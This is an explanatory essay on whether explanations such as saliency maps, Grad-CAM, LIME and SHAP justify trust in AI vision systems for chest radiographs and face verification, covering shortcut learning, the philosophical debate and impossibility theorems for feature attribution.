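# Explainability as a basis for trusting AI vision in medical imaging and facial recognition

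## How vision models reach decisions and how those decisions are explained

In a hospital, an AI vision system takes in a chest radiograph and returns a score for each of several diseases, while a system at an airport gate compares two photographs and returns a score for how alike the faces are. These scores come without explanations, which the research field of explainable AI tries to supply, most often as a heatmap over the image. Many people believe nobody should trust such a system until its users know its visual strategy, meaning which information in the image it uses to reach a decision, and how.

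Whether that demand makes sense depends on what explanations can do, and an explanation can serve one purpose well but be useless for others. An explanation might match what the model computes, reveal that the model has learned the wrong thing, or identify which individual outputs are wrong. It might also help a doctor or a police officer make better decisions, or give a patient or a suspect something to dispute.

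### A chest radiograph in a classifier

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 network on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labelled each image for 14 findings by mining the radiologist's written report. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *CheXNet* (2017), a well-known early pneumonia detector.

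The radiograph is first shrunk to 320 × 320 pixels. The network is convolutional: each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. During training, the network predicts labels for many thousands of images, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the filters to reduce the error, so nobody has to specify what a filter should respond to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined what the filters responded to in a network trained on everyday photographs. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects.

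For the radiograph, the last block of layers produces 1,024 feature maps. Each map is a 10 × 10 grid whose cells record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the chest. The network then averages each map over its 100 cells, a step called pooling, which leaves 1,024 numbers. For each finding, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the class score, z. The function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts this score to a value between 0 and 1, with a score of zero becoming 0.5.

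Pooling discards location, so the final output might be a score of 0.30 for pneumonia with no indication of where in the lungs the evidence was.

Nor is 0.30 a decision yet. Chapagai and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding, choosing the value that gave the best balance on a validation set between catching true cases and avoiding false alarms. An output above the threshold flags the finding. The distance between output and threshold is the margin, and it serves as a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.20. Measured on the scale of z, an output of 0.30 clears it by about 0.5 and an output of 0.90 by about 3.6. Both are flags, but the model is much more confident in the second. (The same team also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into 400 patches, lets every patch exchange information with every other, and has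 no final averaging step.)

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DenseNet-121 averaged 0.847 on patients from the NIH hospital who were held out of training. External validation is a harder test because it uses data from a site that supplied no training data. At Stanford Hospital, the average over eight shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the average over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists labelled those images more accurately than the report-mining software labelled the NIH ones.

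AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, while a doctor receives a decision about whether each case is flagged. At Stanford the model still ranked oedema (fluid in the lungs) well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But the NIH threshold was wrong for Stanford's images, and the share of oedema cases that the model flagged fell from 42% to under 1%, or one of the 121 in the test set. AUROC can also be used to evaluate a warning signal instead of a diagnosis. Failure detection means identifying which individual outputs are probably wrong without knowing the true label, so the signal has to rank correct decisions above mistaken ones.

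Models can also fail at a new site because they have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall. Drains and collapsed lungs therefore appear together in training images, and a network can score well by detecting drains, though it would be worst at finding patients who have not yet been treated. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortcut among several documented cases, along with pneumonia models that relied on signs of portable X-ray equipment.

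### Two photographs in a face verification system

Face verification decides whether two images show the same person. It has no fixed list of classes, since a traveller at a passport gate, for example, was almost certainly not in the training data. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) splits the process into enrolment, when the system stores a record of a known face, and recognition, when it compares a new face with that record.

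Both photographs go through the same steps. A detector finds the face, and alignment software moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions in a small crop, commonly 112 × 112 pixels. A network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. The system compares the two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vector lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if this similarity exceeds a threshold.

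Training makes the angle between two embeddings indicate whether the photographs show the same person. The network learns to sort photographs by identity. The largest public training set in the survey has 42 million images of 2 million people. The loss function draws each person's embeddings together and pushes different people's apart. ArcFace, a widely used loss, adds a fixed penalty to the angle between a photograph's embedding and the vector for its identity, so training keeps tightening the clusters even after the network sorts the photographs correctly.

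A verification system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but adds false non-matches, so a single accuracy figure means little. Researchers usually fix the false match rate and report the share of genuine pairs accepted. On IJB-C, a standard benchmark, the best publicly available method in the survey by Kim and colleagues accepted 97.99% of genuine pairs at a threshold that also accepted 0.01% of impostor pairs.

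A false match rate of one in 10,000 comparisons is small for a single traveller at a gate. In identification, the system searches a whole gallery for an unknown face. At the same threshold, one search through a million photographs of other people would produce about a hundred false matches.

The embedding is also harder to interpret than a class score. Kim and colleagues note that the network blends scars, expression, age and every other visible cue into one list, and that it is hard to tell which of them produced a match. An explanation has to account for a relation between two images, so methods built for single-image classifiers need adapting.

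### How attribution methods make their maps

An attribution method gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to an output. A saliency map (or attribution map) displays the scores as a heatmap. Methods define "contribution" in different ways, and this alone can make their maps of the same decision differ.

**Raw gradients.** In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. They mapped the absolute value, so brightening a highlighted pixel could either raise or lower the score. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels.

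A gradient describes the effect of only tiny changes, and in deep networks it is erratic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with successive video frames of a weightlifter, in which the gradient for the class "barbell" changes much faster than the score does. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as an all-black one, to the real image, and multiplies each pixel's total by how far the pixel differs from the reference.

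**Grad-CAM.** This is one of the most common methods in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last feature maps instead of carrying it all the way to the pixels. Deep layers hold more meaningful patterns, and they still keep a rough record of location. For a class c the method has two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

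Here y is the score for class c before it is converted to a probability, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at row i, column j. The derivative ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the class score changes as that value changes. Averaging the derivatives over all Z cells gives αₖ, which measures how important feature map k is to the class. The second line multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the final map L keeps only the places that count towards the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

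For the radiograph classifier, L has 100 cells. Software stretches it to 320 × 320 pixels and smooths it, which makes it look much more precise than the calculation behind it. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier technique, class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Class activation mapping uses the classifier's own final weights as αₖ and works only for networks that go straight from average pooling to class scores. DenseNet-121 is such a network, and its full map, before ReLU, is the class score (minus its constant) distributed over the grid.

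**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Where hiding a patch makes the output drop, the patch gets a high score:

Rᵢ = f(image) − f(image with patch i hidden)

In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a grey square made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". The method is attractive because it is close to an experiment on the model. However, it is slow, since the network must be run again for every position of the square. Grey squares are also unusual in photographs, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the square itself. Samek and colleagues describe a refinement that fills the covered area with generated image content instead.

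**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hid many regions at once and fitted a simple model to the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the procedure into segmentation, perturbation and attribution. First an algorithm cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Then the software makes many copies with random superpixels blanked out (Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000) and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally it fits a linear model g, which predicts the classifier's output f from a list of which superpixels remain visible. The fit minimises

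Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of visible superpixels, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weight of each superpixel is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues were frank about a limit: if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of superpixels can explain it. A radiograph model that relied on the overall contrast of one hospital's scanner would escape in the same way.

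**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are now image regions and the payout is the model's output. Region i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of regions and S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when region i joins the set S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average effect of adding region i, over every order in which the regions could appear.

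Averaging matters when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model outputs 0.80 for collapsed lung if the lung edge, a chest drain or both are visible, and 0.10 if neither is. In an image that shows both, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. Under SHAP, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 0.70, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore averages 0.35, and the two scores plus the base value of 0.10 equal the output of 0.80.

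Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model is changed to depend on it more. The proof does not define what "absent" means for part of an image. A network cannot accept an image with a region missing, so the software fills the region in, often with material from other images, and the choice of filling affects the scores. An exact calculation also covers every possible set of regions, and the number of sets doubles with each added region (30 regions give over a billion), so practical versions use a sample of the sets.

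**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, began with the output and divided it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, down to the pixels. The total must stay the same at every layer. In their basic rule, unit k passes its relevance Rₖ down to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

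Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all of k's inputs. If a unit with relevance 0.6 had inputs contributing 3 and −1, they receive 0.9 and −0.3. The map can therefore show evidence against a class as well as for it. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue slides, red pixels favour the class and blue ones contradict it. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints, and several different rules satisfy them, so two maps can both carry the name and still differ.

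Gradients, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation need access to the network's internals, while occlusion, LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP only require submitting altered images and reading the outputs. Reyes, Meier and colleagues point out in *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2020) that the second group is therefore easier to use with commercial products, whose makers often withhold access to the internals.

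All six produce maps of locations in the image, so a highlighted region over the heart doesn't show whether the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker wire drove the score. Other forms of explanation are meant to supply this information. Example-based explanations present similar reference cases or learned prototypes beside the new image. Concept-based explanations measure how far an output depends on a named feature, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule. Counterfactual images show how the scan would have to differ for the model to give another answer. Models that handle both images and text can also generate written rationales, though Durak and colleagues warn that these may be plausible stories composed after the fact.

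### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses to reach its decision. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a human expert. A radiologist can judge plausibility by eye, but measuring faithfulness requires testing the model.

A figure in *CheXNet* illustrates the difference. It shows a class activation map over the radiograph of a patient with a collapsed right lung and a chest tube. According to the caption, which a radiologist wrote, the model detects the abnormal lung and so correctly predicts pneumothorax. This reading is plausible, but the tube is in the image too, and models are known to use chest tubes as a shortcut for this diagnosis. The map is also coarse. At CheXNet's input size of 224 pixels, this type of network ends in a 7 × 7 grid, so a tube and the lung around it can easily share a cell. Finding out which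 one mattered would require erasing the tube and checking whether the score fell.

If the model had relied on the tube, a sharp map of the tube would have been faithful but implausible, and it would have been a useful warning. A map of the lung would have been plausible but unfaithful, which Durak and colleagues consider more worrying because nobody can distinguish it by inspection from a good explanation of a good model.

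### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system is trustworthy if its outputs are good enough, in the setting where people use it, to justify acting on them. Trust is a person's willingness to act on those outputs, so people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME then showed that one prediction rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Here the explanation appropriately lowered trust in the classifier, but a convincing heatmap over a wrong diagnosis could raise trust in a system that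 deserves less.

Reliance is how people act on the AI's advice. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, as when an officer acts on a false match, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Researchers measure both in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of images under different conditions, such as with and without AI. If a system is right on 80 out of 100 scans, a doctor who always agrees with it over-relies 20 times, and one who always overrules it under-relies 80 times. If heatmaps lead a doctor to agree with the system on ten more scans, the effect on patients depends entirely on which scans those are, which a questionnaire about trust does not measure.

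## The arguments for and against making trust depend on explanation

Three arguments support requiring people to understand a model's visual strategy before they trust it. The first is about whether to believe a good test score, the second is about how developers improve a model, and the third is about what happens once a hospital or police force starts using it. Each argument requires a different thing of an explanation, so evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

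### A model can be right for the wrong reason

The argument from trust has four premises:

1. A model can score well by using a shortcut.
2. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too and the score does not give it away.
3. Relying on a model is justified only if there is good reason to expect correct answers on the patients it will actually meet, including those for whom the shortcut fails.
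4. Only knowledge of the model's visual strategy supplies that reason.

Suppose a test set has 100 radiographs with a collapsed lung, 80 of which show a chest drain, and 100 without a collapsed lung, 5 of which show a drain. A model that only detected drains would classify 175 of the 200 correctly, or 87.5%. But it would miss all 20 collapsed lungs without a drain, which are the ones a hospital would most want it to find.

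Researchers have documented shortcuts of this kind, so the dispute is mostly about whether trust requires knowing the network's strategy. A tester who scored the 20 drain-free cases separately would find the failure without an explanation. But the tester would have to think of drains first, and a network can pick up cues that nobody thought to check. The argument is therefore strong if explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts, and much weaker if they only confirm ones people already suspected.

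Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that medical experts must be able to retrace, on demand, how a machine reached its decision, although they concede that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions. They distinguish explainability, which means identifying the parts of a model that contributed to an output, from "causability", which is how far an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding in a particular context of use. A heatmap that marks the heart without showing which of its features mattered provides explainability but little causability.

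### Developers can repair a strategy they can see

According to the argument from accuracy, explanation leads to better models, whoever uses them. This assumes that some errors come from flaws in the data or in what the model learned from them, that an accuracy score does not show where those flaws are, and that a developer who sees how the model reaches its decisions can find and correct them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, because this exposed problems in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. The records were largely accounts, inspection reports and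 trouble tickets, whose entries have meanings that an engineer can check. It is less clear how much of this applies to images, because individual pixels don't have such meanings.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) add in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays to trial it.

Explanations don't need to be as good for this argument as for the argument from trust. A developer can look for a pattern across thousands of heatmaps, and some wrong ones do little harm unless they all err in the same direction. But this argument gives a doctor reading a scan no reason to want a heatmap.

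### Conditions change, and people want reasons they can contest

The argument from deployment is that accuracy measured in one place and year may not last, because hospitals replace scanners and populations change, and that someone who knows which cues a model uses can foresee which changes will break it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that rightly treats an address near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer when a scan is doubtful. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep using the address this way and overdiagnose people from that area. Unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise afterwards, since nobody can see how the removed tumour would have developed.

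Anyone who knew that the algorithm used addresses could have predicted this. Some failures at new sites are different. The chest model that almost stopped flagging oedema at Stanford had the wrong threshold. A heatmap would probably not have shown this, but a weekly count of flagged cases would have.

The other claim assumes that anyone harmed by a wrong output is entitled to challenge it, and that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing its grounds. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns public decision-making, treats the ability to explain a rationale as key to challenging an outcome, and as the difference between accountability and merely providing information. Legal rights to an explanation rest on a similar idea.

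The assumption that people must know the grounds for a decision to contest it is too strong. A man arrested on a false face match can produce an alibi, or ask how many false matches to expect in a search of that size, without learning what the network responded to in his photograph. A heatmap centred on his eyes might give him nothing to dispute, but evidence that the match depended on a shadow would be more useful to him.

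A recommendation can contain value judgements that are worth contesting but are not in the image. Véliz and colleagues worry about such hidden judgements, for instance about how much pain a longer life is worth. A diagnostic model's threshold also contains a value judgement, because it sets how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms, and saliency maps do not show it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

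### Medicine already uses treatments it cannot explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a general requirement to explain medical AI is unfounded and could harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London thinks that when causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of the mechanism.

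He wants more evidence than a benchmark score. He would restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. But he would not give up accuracy for simplicity, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge.

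One of London's examples is a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues took the case as a reason to prefer a more transparent model, even a less accurate one, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network's predictions about who dies under standard care were right, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs care. That seems correct, but the distinction helps only after somebody has noticed the asthma pattern. A trial that used the network to decide who needs care might also have revealed the pattern, but by harming patients.

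Véliz and colleagues object to the comparison with drugs because aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new information, and because an algorithm's makers decide how it works. Yet they also think only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment in their factory example, a view close to London's.

Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate, because such machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay drew the opposite lesson from imaging equipment, saying that doctors rely on MRI without really understanding it. Both can be right, since an operator needs to know when the machine goes wrong but often doesn't need to understand the physics. Explanations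 or testing might show operators when an AI system goes wrong.

Cinà and colleagues' better reply is that nobody has to choose between explanation and trials. They accept that explanation is no substitute for a trial, but note that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Few imaging models have met London's standard. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies, most of which offered explanations. Several reported accuracy or sensitivity above 90%, but many relied on internal tests or curated public datasets, and none established that a model was ready for broad use.

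### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position like London's with a theory of knowledge. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. In their version, computational reliabilism, medical staff are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable algorithm produced them. The formal statement compares two probabilities:

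P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable process by luck)

A run of good results is therefore not enough without some reason to think it was not luck. For this, Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations, none of which requires seeing inside the network. The indicators are checks of results against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are an artefact of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

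They also argue that explanations cannot justify trust. A heatmap comes from a second algorithm, which doctors understand no better than they understand the network. The belief that the heatmap represents the network therefore needs its own justification, and explaining the second algorithm would only raise the same problem again.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Grad-CAM's calculation, for example, fits on two lines. The formula cannot guarantee that its map matches the network's strategy, but researchers can test this by erasing the parts of the image that the map highlights, much as they test the network itself against known diagnoses. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, an explanation method could then be trusted because it is reliable. They also count transparency as a further indicator of reliability, and in one passage they call it necessary, which Véliz and colleagues find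 hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory.

Durán and Jongsma separate justified belief from justified action. For example, if a reliable algorithm finds that a preterm baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can justify their decision by the same result and the same concern for safety.

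When the doctor and the system disagree about the diagnosis itself, which one is more reliable can depend on the level at which reliability is assessed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this as an objection to the obvious rule of deferring to the more reliable one. Suppose a model is right on 92% of all chest radiographs and a radiologist on 89%, but on images from portable machines the figures are 75% and 86%. The radiologist should probably not defer on a portable image. But every image belongs to many categories, and the rule does not specify which one to use. Knowing the model's visual strategy might help by suggesting where its reliability is likely to drop.

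*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory by adding complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, to the indicators of reliability. The team's record then matters as well as the model's. *Beyond transparency* (2025) takes the stricter view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. In its example, an algorithm labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Transparency could seem to justify believing the label, but the reliability indicators would show that the algorithm is unreliable. The drawback is that a doctor or police officer could be justified in this sense yet have little to tell the person affected beyond the system's record.

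### False reassurance about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations offer false hope. According to Cinà and colleagues, their argument is that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but not for judging a single case. A doctor looking at one patient's explanation too often cannot tell whether it is sensible and falls back on an unwarranted intuition. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on CheXNet, considers saliency maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

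Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mostly to certain kinds of data. If a method singles out a patient's glucose level in an electronic record, the doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether it should matter. A pixel means nothing by itself, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. This is a fair defence of explainable AI as a whole, but it implies that the objection largely holds for medical imaging.

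*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) offers a reply that does apply to images. It argues that an explanation made after the fact can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on the reasons human experts give, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgement. Unlike a heatmap, however, a human expert can answer follow-up questions. The paper cites a trial in which saliency maps helped radiologists follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones, but it also acknowledges studies in which explanations made over-reliance worse. On this defence, trials are needed to determine how useful a heatmap is.

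### Interpretable models in place of explained ones

Rudin accepts that people need to understand high-stakes models, but she thinks developers should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Developers constrain the form of an interpretable model so that people can follow its actual calculation. She argues that an explanation that completely matched a black box would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases, such as one in ten if it is right 90% of the time, and users cannot know which cases those are.

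An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without accurately describing how the model calculates them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict many of the outputs correctly even if the model doesn't use race. Rudin also shows that two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

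Her argument that explanations must be wrong shows only that they must be incomplete. The statement "Erasing the drain lowers this score from 0.80 to 0.10" could be entirely true of a model without being able to replace the model. The husky example is a stronger objection to relying on explanations, because a map that looks the same for two classes cannot show why the model chose one over the other.

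Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Holzinger and colleagues see an inherent tension, with the best-performing methods often the least transparent. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth. Her best evidence comes from tabular data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors, was no better at predicting rearrest than three rules based on age, sex and past offences. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images, and claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Her proposed mandate would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so London would have little reason to object to it.

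*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems do not fit such models, and reports the argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, opaque or not. *No silver bullet* objects that even a decision tree can be hard to read. A path through the tree might test age, smoking and nodule size when size alone settled the answer, so a person reading the path sees irrelevant reasons alongside the correct one. Software can efficiently remove the irrelevant tests from a decision tree's explanation, and the result is still exactly faithful to the tree, so this objection does little to weaken Rudin's main claim.

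### Five questions for the evidence

Much of this disagreement turns on what explanations actually do, which researchers can investigate by asking five questions.

1. **Is the explanation faithful to the model?** Rudin doubts that it can be. The arguments from trust and accuracy both need it to be, at least in the respects that matter, because an account of some other strategy would mislead the doctor and the developer alike.
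2. **Does it reveal shortcuts?** The argument from trust depends on this most heavily, and in particular on shortcuts that nobody suspected. Developers need it for repairs, and hospitals need it to foresee which changes will break a model. If ordinary testing finds shortcuts just as well, the case for relying on London's trials or on Durán and Jongsma's indicators becomes stronger.
3. **Does it mark individual errors?** Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam deny that present methods are fit for this. The argument from trust needs it only where the aim is to decide whether to accept a particular output, and the argument from accuracy can do without it.
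4. **Do people decide better with it?** The defence by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring stands or falls here, and the question applies London's own standard to explanations. A faithful map could fail this test if doctors misread it, and an unfaithful one could conceivably pass.
5. **Does it help someone contest a decision?** The claim that affected people need reasons depends on this. An explanation could satisfy a developer and a radiologist and still fail a suspect or a patient, who needs grounds that a non-specialist can understand and check.

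## Mathematical limits on what attribution maps can show

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is partly a mathematical question. A heatmap condenses a long calculation into a short summary, so different models must sometimes produce the same map. This is a problem if those models behave differently in ways the user cares about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that models with the same SHAP or integrated gradients map can differ in this way.

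The behaviour in question is how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest of the input stays the same. Someone checking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray as a shortcut wants to know this about the watermark's pixels. If changing those pixels doesn't change the output, the model is not sensitive to the watermark, at least for changes of that size.

### Completeness and linearity

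The proof applies to every attribution method with two properties, both defined by comparing the input x with a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference image or a set of training images. If it is a set, f(baseline) is the average output over the set.

A method is complete if the scores Φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − f(baseline)

If a model's features do not interact, the model can be written as f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). An attribution method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the score that feature would get from its own function alone.

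SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula for integrated gradients as

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The method is complete because adding up the slopes along the whole path recovers the total change in output. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete and linear, so the theorem does not apply to them.

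### A one-pixel example

In a simple example, an image has one pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The baseline is black and the actual image is white. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1. Model C starts at 1 at x = 0, dips, and is identical to model A from x = 0.8 upwards.

With only one feature, completeness gives that feature the entire change in output:

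| Model | Output for black | Output for white | Attribution | Slope at white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same figure for B by averaging the slope along the path. The slope is 4 over the first half and −2 over the second, so the average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.

Darkening the white pixel slightly, to 0.9, lowers the output of A to 0.9 but raises the output of B to 1.2. A user who took the score of 1 to mean that brightness here increases the output would be right about A but wrong about B, and could not tell from the score which model it came from. Model C responds to the darkening exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero, which a user could easily take to mean that the model ignores the pixel.

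### Why the result covers large networks

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any input, any behaviour near that input, and any number as the attribution, there is a model with that behaviour and that attribution.

The construction starts with a sum of one-feature functions, so linearity allows each feature to be handled separately. Close to xⱼ, the function for feature j follows the chosen behaviour, g. Further away it continues as a straight line. By completeness, the feature's score is

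Φⱼ = g(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

The first term is fixed. Adjusting the slope of the distant line changes the second term without affecting anything near xⱼ, so some slope gives whatever score was chosen. This requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image normally does, and a class of models flexible enough to change slope in this way. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and reasonably large ones can reproduce any function the proof requires.

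Suppose a user looks at an attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The user answers "falls" with some probability h that depends only on the attribution. Since a rising model and a falling model can share that attribution, the user is right about the first with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h. Bilodeau and colleagues call the worst-case chance of a correct answer specificity for one kind of model and sensitivity for the other, and their theorem is that

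specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), so in the worst case no rule for reading the scores is better than guessing.

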